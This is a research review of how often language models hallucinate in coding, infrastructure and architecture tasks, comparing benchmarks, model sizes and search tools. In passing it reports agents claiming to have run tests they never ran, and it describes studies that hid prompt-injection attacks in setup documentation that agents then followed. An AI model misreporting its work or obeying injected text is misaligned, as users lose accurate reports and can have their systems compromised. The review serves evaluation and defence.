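Models can hallucinate more often when the same kind of request sounds more routine. Dasu and colleagues wrapped each request in one of ten standard phrasings. The hallucination rate was 64% when the request was for an example in internal documentation and 63% when it was part of modernising a service, but 44% for a "quick question" and 43% when the user claimed to be learning the language. Rates fell in between when the phrasing mentioned a deadline or a tech lead, so pressure seems to matter less than how routine the request sounds.

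The 21-point difference between documentation and the two question formats is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 8 to 34 points. Each request had only one phrasing, so the groups contained different tasks. The formats stayed in the same order after the researchers adjusted for task type, but a stronger test would give every model the same task in all ten phrasings. If the effect is real, a tool that turns project tickets into prompts could produce more hallucinations than a chat window where people ask questions.

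Differences between requests explained 34% of the variation in outcomes, while differences between models explained 15%. Thirty-three requests led at least 16 of the 17 models to hallucinate, including ten of the twelve requests that named a fictional npm package. Switching to the best model in the test would therefore remove most errors on theoretically impossible requests but leave many errors about fictional packages.

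About 19% of the hallucinations, roughly a tenth of all responses, included a warning but gave the hallucinated answer anyway. A typical one warned that the package might not exist and then gave the install command. Counting these responses as admissions raises the share of responses that admitted a problem from 31% to about 40%. However, a developer who copies the code without reading the explanation gets no benefit from the warning.

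Warnings were more common among models that hallucinated less. They appeared in 4% of the hallucinations from CodeLlama 7B and CodeGemma 7B, and in 29% of those from the three models with the lowest hallucination rates. Dasu and colleagues suggest that models learn to notice a problem before they learn to act on it. This is plausible, but the study compared finished models and did not follow any model through training. The judge and the human labels agreed on only 67% of cases when classifying how a model hallucinated, so these percentages are approximate.

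Two-thirds of the hallucinations came with no warning. Some would be evident from the code itself, because 47% of all hallucinations involved installing, importing or calling something that does not exist. Another 43% used only real code but made a false claim about it in a comment, a name or the accompanying explanation. Similarly, in 18% of the hallucinations about nonexistent entities, such as packages, the model wrote ordinary working code and attached the fictional name to it.

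### Factual questions without tools

AA-Omniscience measures a different kind of admission, because every question has a correct answer that the model may not know. The original version, which Jackson and colleagues released in November 2025, has 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Software built around OpenAI's GPT-5 drew the questions from official documentation and other authoritative sources, then discarded any that were ambiguous or too easy. The researchers told the models that it was better to admit not knowing than to give a wrong answer.

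Coding requests rarely include such an instruction, and the Dasu requests discouraged caution by treating the fictional package as real. AA-Omniscience may therefore make models look more cautious than they are in everyday programming.

The software questions ask for precise details of languages and libraries. One asks which version of NumPy first accepted an empty list for a particular setting. The correct answer is 1.5.0, and under the grading model's instructions "1.5" is incorrect. Some of the wrong answers counted in the AA hallucination rate are therefore nearly correct rather than invented.

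To find how often a model was wrong overall, multiply its AA hallucination rate by the share of questions it did not get fully right:

*Wrong answers as a share of all questions = (1 − accuracy) × AA hallucination rate*

GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, answered 39% of questions correctly and had an AA hallucination rate of 81%, so it gave wrong answers to about 49% of all questions (0.61 × 0.81). Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 16% correctly and had a rate of 26%, so it gave wrong answers to about 22% (0.84 × 0.26). The table applies the same calculation to four models from the November 2025 results.

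| Model | Correct | AA hallucination rate | Wrong, share of all questions | Abstained or partly correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 12% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | 48% | 31% | 33% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16% | 26% | 22% | 62% |

GPT-5 and Grok 4 answered the same share of questions correctly, but GPT-5 gave ten more wrong answers per hundred questions because it abstained less. Haiku gave the fewest wrong answers because it answered fewer questions, and it also gave the fewest correct ones. Its answers were no more reliable than GPT-5's. Excluding partly correct answers, 42% of Haiku's answers were right, compared with 44% of GPT-5's.

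Haiku was cautious on these questions, but in Churilov's test it refused fewer programming requests than any of the other four models.

Jackson and colleagues found that larger open-weight models were more accurate but did not consistently hallucinate less. Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, scored higher overall than larger and newer versions of Kimi K2 because it guessed less, with an AA hallucination rate of 51%. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B V2 also outscored models of its own size and larger. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* reported an AA hallucination rate of 91% for Gemini 3 Flash, a closed Google model that was otherwise among the most accurate.

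The overall score, called the Omniscience Index, gives one point for a correct answer, takes one away for a wrong answer, and gives nothing for an abstention or a partly correct answer:

*Omniscience Index = 100 × (correct − incorrect) ÷ all questions*

In November 2025, only three of the 36 models scored above zero, the score a model would get by refusing to answer every question. Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, with 4.8.

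### Software engineering scores

Claude Opus 4.1 also led the software engineering section of the original test. In later scores published by the news site Aigazine, the best model varied by programming language. In Python, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 56, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro Preview with 34 and GPT-5.2 with 29. In JavaScript, Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 56 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 50.

These appear to be index scores, which do not show how often a model hallucinated. A model can score 56 by answering 56% of the questions correctly and abstaining on the rest, or by answering 78% correctly and 22% wrongly. Artificial Analysis's current comparison colours the scores for each language from lowest to highest, which helps readers choose between models but does not give a hallucination rate for software questions either. The rates below cover all subjects, including law and medicine, so they are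 only indirect evidence about software.

### Current results

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the original test with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. It removed questions that had become too easy or that it had made public, added new ones, and revised those that were ambiguous or wrong.

The next table combines results from Artificial Analysis' results page on 1 November 2026 with those in its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). "High" and "max" are settings for how much a model reasons before it answers. The results page also labels both Claude entries "default fallback". Figures marked "about" are calculated from the published index using the formulas above.

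| Model and setting | Correct | AA hallucination rate | Wrong, share of all questions | Omniscience Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 11% | about 5% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | about 65% | 50% | about 17% | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 68% | about 69% | about 22% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 4% | about 2% | 46 |

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (max) also had an AA hallucination rate of 50%. The accuracy ranking has since changed, and Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (17 November 2026) puts Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second.

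Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reported a rate of 4.2% for Carbon on the same test, but the tester's own article and results page both give 11% for Carbon and 4% for its predecessor, Argon. The published index of 54 supports the tester's figure. With 58% correct, a rate of 11% gives an index of about 53, which matches the published value after rounding, while 4.2% would give 56. Voss probably reported Argon's rate under Carbon's name.

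Frontier models have improved a great deal on these questions. The closest comparison on the old version is between GPT-5 (high) in November 2025 and GPT-6 Astra (max) in September 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 39% to 63% and the AA hallucination rate fell from 81% to 51%. Wrong answers therefore fell from about 49% of all questions to about 19%.

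Part of that gain may come from the test itself. Jackson and colleagues chose questions that the models of 2025 found difficult, which lowered those models' scores but not those of later models. They also published a tenth of the questions, which developers could have trained on. Neither problem seems large enough to explain a 30-point drop.

Hallucination rates from the two versions are not directly comparable. Gemini 4 Argon's rate was 15% on the old version and 4% on the new one, while GPT-6 Astra's barely changed. Removing faulty questions may partly explain Argon's drop. Argon had been wrong on only about 7.5% of the old questions, so even a few faulty ones could have accounted for many of its errors.

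### Knowing more and guessing less

Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon have the same index score, but out of 100 questions, Fable answers about 20 more correctly than Argon and about 20 more wrongly. Fable has more knowledge, while Argon more often admits that it does not know an answer.

Google's recent models show that developers can improve either accuracy or hallucination rate without improving the other. On the old version, Argon was five points less accurate than its predecessor, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, but Artificial Analysis attributes part of its higher overall ranking to fewer hallucinations. On the new version, Carbon was ten points more accurate than Argon, but its hallucination rate was 11%, up from Argon's 4%.

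A model that knows more can correctly answer some questions it would otherwise have got wrong or declined to answer. Whether it guesses or admits it doesn't know on the remaining questions depends more on whether its training rewarded guessing than on how much it knows. Artificial Analysis now scores accuracy and avoiding hallucinations separately in its general ranking of models, and gives accuracy twice the weight.

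Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future index could subtract half a point for an error instead of a full point. Under that rule, Fable 5.1 would score about 57 and move narrowly ahead of Opus 5.5 and Carbon, while Argon would stay at about 47. If the index subtracted two points per error, Carbon would lead with about 49, Argon would score about 44, and Fable would fall to about 24. A developer who checks every answer against the documentation might reasonably choose Fable, but one whose software acts on unchecked answers would be safer with either Gemini model.

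## What is known about hallucination in software architecture tasks?

It is still unclear whether frontier models hallucinate less than smaller ones in software architecture. Most studies measure how closely a model's text resembles an architect's, and a close match can still contain false or invented statements. The few that record such errors tested older models, a single model or only small ones. In the best comparison by size, GPT-4 gave fewer misleading arguments than two small models, but a misleading argument is not always a hallucination.

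### What counts as a hallucination in a design

Architecture work means deciding how the parts of a system fit together, and why. Two good architects can choose different databases for the same system, so there is often no single correct answer to score a model against. A model has hallucinated if it recommends a database feature nobody ever released. A poor choice, such as splitting a two-person project into 30 services, is bad judgement rather than hallucination, because someone could build those services.

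| Task | What would be a hallucination | What to check it against |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing components | A product, feature or connection that does not exist | Product documentation, package registries, a working prototype |
| Justifying a trade-off | A claim about a component that cannot be true, or a made-up test result | Documentation, measurements, proven limits |
| Recording a decision | A made-up requirement, discussion or rejected alternative | Meeting notes, issue trackers, the people who decided |
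| Recovering a design from code | A component or dependency that the code does not contain | Source code, build files, the running system |
| Describing infrastructure | A resource type or setting that the cloud provider never offered | The provider's published list of valid settings |

Claims about what exists are easier to check than claims about why someone chose it. Software can test an infrastructure file in seconds, but perhaps only the people at a meeting know why they rejected an alternative. Claims about trade-offs are between these two in difficulty. A few can be shown to be false because they contradict a theorem, as with the impossible data stores in the Dasu benchmark, but most depend on traffic, hardware and budget.

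### Invented cloud resources

Infrastructure files provide the clearest count of what models invent. In Terraform, a widely used tool, developers declare the cloud resources they want, such as a database or a storage bucket, and set arguments for each one. Nekrasov, Fossati and colleagues (2025), in *IaC Generation with LLMs*, gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, 458 requests for infrastructure on Amazon Web Services (AWS). Terraform rejected 288 of the resulting scripts and logged 774 errors.

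Of those errors, 326 were arguments that Terraform did not accept, 104 were unsupported blocks (groups of nested settings), and 44 were resource types that do not exist. Some of these could have been real once, so the researchers searched the change history of Terraform's AWS plug-in from 2017 to 2025. Only 17 of the arguments and two of the blocks were outdated. The other 455 elements, 59% of all the errors, had apparently never existed.

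That count is probably somewhat too high. The researchers' software treated an element as invented unless the change history described it as deprecated, so a real argument in the wrong place would also count as invented. In one of the study's examples, Terraform rejected the argument `set_identifier` in a DNS record. AWS DNS records do have an argument with that name, so GPT-4o had probably misplaced it.

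The 455 elements average about one per request, but this is not a hallucination rate like those for packages, because Nekrasov and colleagues do not report how many elements GPT-4o named in total. They also do not report how many scripts contained an invented element. That share cannot be higher than 63%, because the remaining scripts passed Terraform's checks.

Another 205 errors were ordinary coding omissions, mostly of required arguments or blocks. Terraform's checks also accept resources that exist but don't fit the request, much as a check against a package registry passes a real but unsuitable package. When a request called for a serverless cluster for Amazon's message-streaming service, GPT-4o declared a standard cluster instead, and Terraform accepted it.

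Nekrasov and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned Terraform mainly from public projects, which often wrap AWS resources in modules with their own argument names. The model could then mistake one project's names for official ones. They did not test this against the training data. However, giving the model the official documentation and schema in a structured form raised the share of scripts that passed Terraform's checks from 37% to 75%, so much of the problem was evidently missing or unreliable knowledge of the valid settings.

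The error count covers only GPT-4o, so it cannot show whether larger models invent fewer resources. *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (2026) compares large and small models, but it examines whether valid Terraform is also secure, not how often models invent resources.

### Checking decisions against code

An architecture decision record is a short document that describes a design decision, its context and its consequences. An example is the decision to use the testing tool Jest in a project because it works well with TypeScript. Developers can later violate such a decision without noticing, and a model could help catch violations by comparing the records with the code.

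Su, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations*, tested whether language models can detect code that violates architectural decisions, using 980 decision records from 109 open-source projects. Marco-o1, an open-weight model with 7.6 billion parameters, split the records into 1,471 decisions. The researchers kept 1,317, dropping those that a project had rejected, replaced or left as drafts. For each decision, a search tool selected five code excerpts, and Marco-o1 judged whether the code complied, did not comply, or could not settle the question alone. Three other open-weight models, Mistral-Nemo, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B, checked its answers.

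On average, any two of the four models agreed on 83.3% of the decisions, compared with 39.7% expected by chance. Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure, expresses agreement beyond chance as a share of the maximum possible:

*Kappa = (0.833 − 0.397) ÷ (1 − 0.397) ≈ 0.72*

Researchers usually call this substantial agreement. However, the three checkers saw Marco-o1's answer and reasoning before giving their own, which probably raised the figure.

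The researchers also checked 305 decisions by hand. Marco-o1 was right on 91.1% of them, Qwen3 on 90.4%, Mistral-Nemo on 85.2% and Llama 3.1 on 82.9%. Marco-o1 was the smallest model, but its task differed from the others'. All four models had fewer than 15 billion parameters, and the study did not include a frontier model.

The third possible answer, that the code cannot settle the question, is a form of abstention. When this was the correct answer, Marco-o1 gave a verdict anyway 31% of the time, compared with 8% for Llama 3.1. But Llama 3.1 abstained too readily, and was right in only 58% of the cases where it said the code was insufficient.

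Su and colleagues found wrong answers in 92 of the 305 cases and sorted them by cause. The last column applies this report's definition of hallucination.

| Cause of the wrong answer | Cases | Share | Is it a hallucination? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreading the decision's wording or logic | 41 | 45% | Usually not |
| Missing context, such as how the system behaves when running | 26 | 28% | Only if the model made up the missing facts |
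| Gaps in technical knowledge | 17 | 18% | Only if the model made a claim that cannot be true |
| Overgeneralising or assuming things the code did not show | 8 | 9% | Yes, in most cases |

In a typical misreading, a model called a decision fully implemented when the project had implemented only part of it. Only the eight cases in the last row, 2.6% of the decisions checked, resemble hallucinations. The true rate could be higher, because the researchers classified only the wrong answers, and a model can give the right answer for an invented reason.

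The instructions may also have caused some unsupported verdicts, because they required the models to report a violation if none of the code excerpts showed any trace of the decision. If the search tool missed the file that implemented the decision, a model following this rule would wrongly report a violation, whereas a human reviewer would want to see the rest of the code first.

### Recovering a design and its reasons

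When a project has no record of its design decisions, a model can try to work out the design from the code. False claims it makes about the program's structure should be fairly easy to count. An analysis tool can list which parts of the program import or call each other, and a reviewer can look for dependencies that appear only in the model's answer. The reviewer would still need to check whether those dependencies are real, because such tools miss some connections, such as two services that communicate only through a message queue.

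The available evidence concerns the reasons for a design rather than its structure. In a study by Soliman and colleagues, GPT-3.5 explained the design of the Hadoop Distributed File System, a well-known system for storing very large files. It gave a moderate share of the reasons on the researchers' list, along with many that were not on it. The result does not show how many of those extra reasons were false, or whether GPT-3.5 invented any components.

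Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Using LLMs in Generating Design Rationale for Software Architecture Decisions*, also judged the extra reasons. They collected 100 architecture problems from Stack Overflow and GitHub, each with the decision people had reached and their arguments for it. All the discussions took place after the five models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised them. Each model received the problem and the decision and had to supply the reasons.

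The researchers called an argument "insightful" if a human expert had also made it, "helpful" if it was correct but the expert had not mentioned it, "uncertain" if they could not tell whether it was correct, and "misleading" if it was wrong. The table gives the share of misleading arguments for three methods: a plain prompt, a prompt with reasoning steps, and a group of five cooperating agents. The shares come from the published counts because one printed percentage, for Mistral 7B with reasoning steps, does not match the counts.

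| Model | Matched an expert's argument (plain prompt) | Misleading (plain prompt) | Misleading (reasoning steps) | Misleading (agents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 25.0% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 26.5% | 2.7% | 1.9% | 1.4% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 29.5% | 3.2% | 3.1% | 1.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 27.7% | 3.8% | 2.3% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 28.6% | 5.0% | 3.2% | 2.4% |

GPT-4, the most capable of the five, had the lowest share of misleading arguments with every method. With the plain prompt, it gave eight misleading arguments across the 100 problems, while Llama 3 8B gave 20, even though GPT-4 wrote more arguments in total. This is the best available sign that stronger models make fewer false claims about design. The order of the other models is less stable. With agents, Mistral 7B did better than GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, but only by a few arguments.

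All five models are now old, and "misleading" is broader than hallucination. For example, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rationale for running parts of a program in separate processes was that this would use system resources more efficiently, but it left out the overhead of passing data between the processes. This error is faulty reasoning about a trade-off rather than an invention.

The uncertain arguments made up 4% to 5% of the total on average, more than the misleading ones, and some could be false. Zhou and colleagues found that neither reasoning steps nor agents reduced this share much, probably because the models and the raters both lacked details of the projects. One researcher did the main scoring and three others reviewed it.

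### Similarity to a human text

Studies of how well models write decision records mostly avoid such judgements by comparing the output with the original record. *Can LLMs Generate Architectural Design Decisions?* (Dhar, Vaidhyanathan and Varma, 2024) was an early attempt that used 95 records and models ranging from GPT-2 to GPT-4. GPT-4 wrote relevant decisions without being given examples, though not as well as people did. Later studies used far more records.

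These comparisons rely on scores such as ROUGE-1, which counts shared words, and BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare meaning. Neither checks whether anything in the text exists. A common form of ROUGE-1 is:

*ROUGE-1 = 2 × words in common ÷ total words in both texts*

Suppose the original record is "We will store sessions in Redis". Redis is a real data store. If a model writes "We will keep session data in PostgreSQL", that is a workable alternative, but it scores only 6 ÷ 13, or 0.46, because it shares just three words with the original. "We will store sessions in Redis SessionVault" scores 12 ÷ 13, or 0.92, even though Redis SessionVault is a made-up product.

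Results from real models show how misleading the scores can be. *DRAFT-ing Architectural Design Decisions using LLMs* (Dhar, Kakran and colleagues, 2025) used 4,344 records, 870 of them to test how well models write a decision from its context. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a BERTScore of 0.812, or 0.815 with two similar records as examples. Gemma 3 4B, a Google model small enough to run on modest hardware, scored 0.805 without examples and 0.843 with them.

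Length probably explains much of the difference between GPT-5 and Gemma, the model with 4 billion parameters, so the difference does not show that Gemma makes better decisions or invents less. The median human decision was 73 tokens long. Gemma averaged 79 tokens when it had examples, while GPT-5 averaged 605 with examples and 672 without. A longer answer has more room for inventions, but also for sound explanations that the original author left out.

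*Context Matters* (Gupta, Dhar and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a model benefits from seeing a project's earlier decisions, using more than 4,500 decision records from 750 projects. Four models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-235B, GLM-4.6 and Gemma 3 4B) each wrote records from their titles. They were given either no earlier records, all of them, the first few, the most recent few, or those most similar to the title.

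Without earlier records, BERTScores ranged from 0.815 for Gemma to 0.820 for Gemini. With the three most recent records, they ranged from 0.831 for Gemma to 0.844 for Gemini. The small model with some project history scored higher than any of the large models without it. Earlier records might also reduce invented details, because they show which database or framework a project uses. But they could equally lead the model to repeat a decision that the project has since abandoned. The study did not count either kind of mistake.

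Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their scores measure how faithfully a model reproduces the original record, which may itself be poor. Some records replace the reasoning with a link to a wiki page, and others depend on things only the team knew. In these cases, a model that writes a complete explanation loses points for including what the human author omitted.

The arguments that Zhou and colleagues collected provide a more direct test because they were both compared with human experts' arguments and judged for correctness. With the plain prompt, GPT-4 matched the experts least often but had the smallest share of misleading arguments, while Llama 3 8B matched them second most often and had the largest share. Ranking the models by similarity to the experts would therefore have put the most reliable one last. The experts gave about two arguments per decision and the models more than four,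 so even a model that made no mistakes would have had many unmatched arguments.

### Expert preference

Expert ratings do not solve the problem either. In a study by Dhar and colleagues, two of the authors rated 64 cases, and one senior and two junior architects rated 14 of the same cases. The raters gave each output one to five stars for architectural correctness, without knowing which method had produced it.

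The paper's preferred model had received extra training on decision records and also saw examples. The architects gave their highest ratings to models that saw examples but had no extra training. For decisions, these outputs averaged 3.82 stars for correctness, compared with 2.82 for the paper's preferred model. The architects liked the fuller explanations but also noticed hallucinations, commenting that these outputs sometimes "invent unsupported details".

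A sound design can also contain made-up details. The paper describes one output as architecturally correct until it began to hallucinate, and a single star rating had to cover both. The ratings also depended heavily on who gave them. The senior architect's scores accounted for most of the architects' preference, while the junior architects saw little difference between the methods. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the two authors' agreement on correctness was only 0.21 for decisions and 0.26 for full records.

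A model can hardly write a full record from its title alone without inventing details. The median title in this collection was eight tokens long, and the junior architects repeatedly said this was too little to work out the details. Leaving gaps for the architect to fill would be more careful, but it would lower the model's similarity score, while a plausible guess would raise it.

### The smallest study that would answer the question

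None of these studies directly compares how often frontier and smaller models hallucinate in architecture work. The easiest way to start would be to repeat the Terraform test with two models, ideally a frontier model and a smaller one from the same developer and year. Both would answer the same 458 requests without tools. Software would then check every resource type, block and argument against a fixed version of the AWS plug-in, counting misplaced settings separately from invented ones.

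As with packages, the results should include a mention-level rate, a generation-level rate and the number of refusals.

The number of requests needed depends on how large a difference the researchers want to detect. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two models' shares of scripts with an invention, a standard approximation for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level is:

*Requests per model ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²*

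Detecting a drop from 30% to 15% would take about 120 requests, while detecting a drop from 20% to 15% would take about 900. A test using the existing 458 requests would detect a large advantage for the frontier model but could miss a small one.

Design work would need a second part with human reviewers. Each model could describe the components and dependencies of about 120 projects published after its training data ended, then write one decision record for each project from a short brief. Half the briefs would leave out a necessary fact, such as the expected traffic, to see whether the model points out the gap or makes up a number. Two reviewers who don't know which model wrote what would compare each claim with the code and the brief and mark it as supported, false or impossible to check. The claims that can't be checked should be counted separately, because treating them as either true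 or false could change which model looks better.

The study should also include human work for comparison. *Compared to What?* (2026) argues this for security flaws in infrastructure code. Without a human reference, a high count could mean that the models write insecure code, that they write more infrastructure per file, or that the scanner flags almost everything. Hallucination counts need a human reference for the same reason. The reference scripts in the original Terraform benchmark had many faults, and only 59% passed Terraform's planning check before Nekrasov and colleagues repaired them.

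## What changes when a model can search, run code and read the repository?

Tools catch many invented packages and functions, mainly because a nonexistent name causes an error that the model can read and fix. They help much less when someone has registered a malicious package under the invented name, or when a model makes a false claim about code that runs. In a February 2026 test, web search halved the hallucination rate in code from an OpenAI model but did not lower it for an Anthropic model. Agents can also misreport their own work, such as by claiming to have run tests they never ran.

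### From a failed install to a working program

Park (2025), a researcher at the security company Trend Micro, describes one invented package in a report also titled *Slopsquatting*. Park asked OpenAI's Deep Research, an agent that searches the web before it answers, for a simple web application. The code crashed, and the agent recommended installing `starlette-reverse-proxy` to fix it. The name is plausible because Starlette is a real Python web framework and a reverse proxy is a common part of a web service. But PyPI had no such package, so the install failed.

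A coding agent with a terminal can carry out the whole repair itself:

1. The model writes code that needs the package and runs `pip install starlette-reverse-proxy`.
2. The install fails, and the agent software adds the error message to the text that the model reads next.
3. The model, which now has evidence against the name, looks for an existing package or writes the proxy code itself with an ordinary web library.
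4. The model runs the program again and repeats the cycle if another error appears.

If the repair works, the finished program does not contain `starlette-reverse-proxy`, the package name the model invented. A study that counts every name the model wrote would therefore record a hallucination that a study of only the finished program would miss. For security, the attempted installs matter most, because a malicious package can run its code during installation.

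Repairs can also go wrong. In Park's example, the invented package was itself a suggested fix for an earlier error.

Invented functions and options are harder to catch by running the code, because Python reports many of them only when it reaches the line that uses them. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `json.loads(s, ignore_comments=True)`, which calls a real function with an option it does not have. If that line is in a backup routine that runs only when a settings file is damaged, the agent's tests can pass without reaching it. Languages such as Scala check most calls before the program starts, so an agent that compiles code in one of them would find more of these errors.

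Reading the repository can prevent some guesses. A project's dependency list shows which packages it already uses, and a library's source code shows which options each function accepts.

### When the loop gives no warning

If a slopsquatting attacker has registered `starlette-reverse-proxy` before the agent tries to install it, the same command succeeds and the agent sees no error. *PackMonitor* (2026) describes how an invalid dependency can break a build, while a malicious one can run the attacker's code wherever the agent is working, steal data and reach other systems. If the attacker also includes a working proxy, the finished program will do what the user asked.

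Agents could check who published a package and when, but they rarely do so unless asked. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) tested seven models in four coding-agent products by hiding attacks in ordinary project setup instructions. The agents installed packages from untrusted sources almost every time. The same models detected the attacks when asked whether anything was wrong.

Spracklen and colleagues similarly found in 2024 that GPT-4 Turbo could recognise most of its own invented packages when asked. In both cases, the models had relevant knowledge that they did not use while doing the task. However, the newer study took its packages from the project's documentation, so it measures how well agents check dependencies, not how often they invent them.

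The paper also shows that reading a repository can introduce false information. It cites earlier work in which no attack on well-defended agents succeeded when written as an explicit instruction, but 11.6% to 33.5% succeeded when the same text appeared in documentation that the agent reused.

Running the code also does little to catch false technical claims, such as the Intel memory guarantee that gpt-oss 120B made up in the Dasu test. That error would appear only if two processor cores used the same memory at the wrong moment, so looking up the Intel manual would be a better check than running the program again.

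| What the model invents | If the agent runs the code | If the agent searches or reads |
|---|---|---|
| A package nobody has registered | The install fails | The registry has no page for it |
| A package that an attacker has since registered | The install succeeds, and malware may run | A recent date or unknown publisher may look suspicious |
| A function or option missing from a real library | An error appears if the agent runs or compiles that line | The documentation or source code lists the real ones |
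| A false technical claim about working code | Usually nothing happens | Official documentation may contradict it |

### Search and model size in HalluHard

Fan and colleagues tested the effect of search in HalluHard, a benchmark that covers law, medicine, research and programming. The coding part has 200 opening questions about Python, R, Scala and Elixir. One asks for five Scala libraries that implement a gossip protocol, a way for machines in a cluster to pass updates to one another. Another model writes a natural follow-up question after each of the first two answers, so each conversation has three turns and each tested model gives 600 answers.

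GPT-5 mini, with web search, judges each answer. It looks for install commands with nonexistent packages or versions, imports of things that do not exist, and calls to invented functions or with invented options. A single invention is enough to count the whole answer as a hallucination:

*HalluHard coding rate = answers with at least one invention ÷ all answers*

The judge receives the whole answer because a function the model defined a few lines earlier would look invented from the call alone.

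This rate resembles the generation-level rate for packages but covers many more kinds of invention, so the results are unsurprisingly far higher than the 2% to 3% Churilov found for packages alone.

| Model | Reasoning setting | Web search | HalluHard coding rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | Minimal | No | 71.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | Minimal | No | 54.7% |
| GPT-5 | None | No | 50.3% |
| GPT-5 | Medium | No | 41.2% |
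| GPT-5.2 | None | No | 36.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | Medium | No | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | Medium | Yes | 15.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | High | No | 62.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | High | No | 37.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | High | No | 25.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | High | Yes | 29.0% |

Larger models invented less in both families. Among the GPT-5 models, most of the improvement came between nano and mini. The rate fell another 4.4 points from mini to the standard model, but that drop is small enough to be chance, and the standard model's training data also extended four months later. Among the Claude models, the rate fell 25 points from Haiku to Sonnet and another 11.5 from Sonnet to Opus, although these models may differ in training as well as size.

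Search cut GPT-5.2's rate by 16.4 points, or about half, and the rate fell in all four languages. Claude Opus 4.5's rate was slightly higher with search. That increase could be due to chance, and most of it came from Elixir, where the rate rose from 23.3% to 32.0%.

Opus can use search effectively outside code: on medical guidelines, search reduced its hallucination rate from 85.6% to 29.2%, a much larger improvement than GPT-5.2's. When it wrote code, Opus may have searched less often or found pages about the wrong version of a library. The rates alone do not show whether either happened, but they do show that adding a search tool does not guarantee fewer hallucinations in code.

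### Dividing the credit

For OpenAI's models, it is possible to split the improvement into steps. The rate fell by 55.2 points from GPT-5 nano to GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search:

*20.7 (nano to standard GPT-5) + 13.5 (GPT-5 to GPT-5.2) + 4.6 (reasoning) + 16.4 (search) = 55.2 points*

By this calculation, search accounts for about 30% of the total, and the larger size and newer version together account for about 62%. But these shares depend on the order of the steps. Fan and colleagues tested search only with GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, so nobody knows how much it would have helped a small model. If search had halved GPT-5 nano's rate, it would have removed more than 35 percentage points, and nano could then have done better than the standard GPT-5 without search.

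Reasoning lowered the overall hallucination rates of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 but raised their rates in Python, from 28.7% to 34.7% for GPT-5 and from 22.7% to 30.0% for GPT-5.2. DeepSeek-V3.2's overall rate was higher with reasoning (74.6%) than without it (67.8%). Reasoning can't supply a fact that the model never learned. In the legal part of HalluHard, it also led GPT-5.2 to make more claims and cite more sources, which gave the model more chances to make mistakes.

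A separate experiment by Fan and colleagues suggests why search can help where reasoning does not. They asked models 350 short questions, none about programming, including some about obscure real artworks and research papers and others about fictional ones. The models made up answers more often about the obscure real items, which a web search can find, and abstained more often on the fictional ones. But the models in the Dasu test readily accepted fictional packages, so this caution may not extend to requests for code.

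In HalluHard, hallucination rates for coding fell from the first turn to the third, while rates in the other three subjects rose. Fan and colleagues attribute the fall to narrower requests, since a conversation might start with writing a whole program and end with fixing one function. Developers who break up a task may therefore see fewer hallucinations than those who ask for everything at once.

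The main uncertainty is the judge's accuracy. Two postgraduates checked more than 120 claims from ten answers to research questions, and the judge's decisions matched theirs 97.0% of the time on whether a source existed and 87.9% on whether it supported the claim. That check did not cover code. The judge may count a real but obscure Elixir function as invented if it cannot find the documentation. This could partly explain why most models had higher hallucination rates in Elixir and Scala than in Python.

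The scoring also favours short answers, because a response with ten function calls has more chances to include an invented one than a response with two. If GPT-5.2 wrote less code when it had search, some of its improvement would come from writing less.

### Coding agents that could have checked

HalluHard gives models a search tool but no terminal or repository. In 2025, Park tested complete coding agents for Trend Micro, which sells security products and so has a commercial interest in the threat. An AI model wrote 100 web-development tasks for the test and was told to make them require several libraries created in the previous 12 months. Eleven models without agent tools attempted every task.

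Park then took the ten tasks with the most invented packages and ran them by hand in three coding agents: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor, which offers models from several companies. Park gave Cursor extra tools for looking up documentation, planning and searching the web. Park found that the coding agents roughly halved the number of invented packages, and that Cursor with the extra tools had the fewest.

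These results probably overstate the benefit of tools. Park chose the ten tasks because the models had done badly on them, so a second attempt would probably have gone better even without tools. The study also counted some real names as invented packages, including `opentelemetry`, the import name of a real library. Churilov had to correct the same mistake.

The comparison between Cursor and the other agents also does not isolate the effect of the tools. Cursor chose a model automatically for each request, so its lower rate could come from the extra tools, a different model or both.

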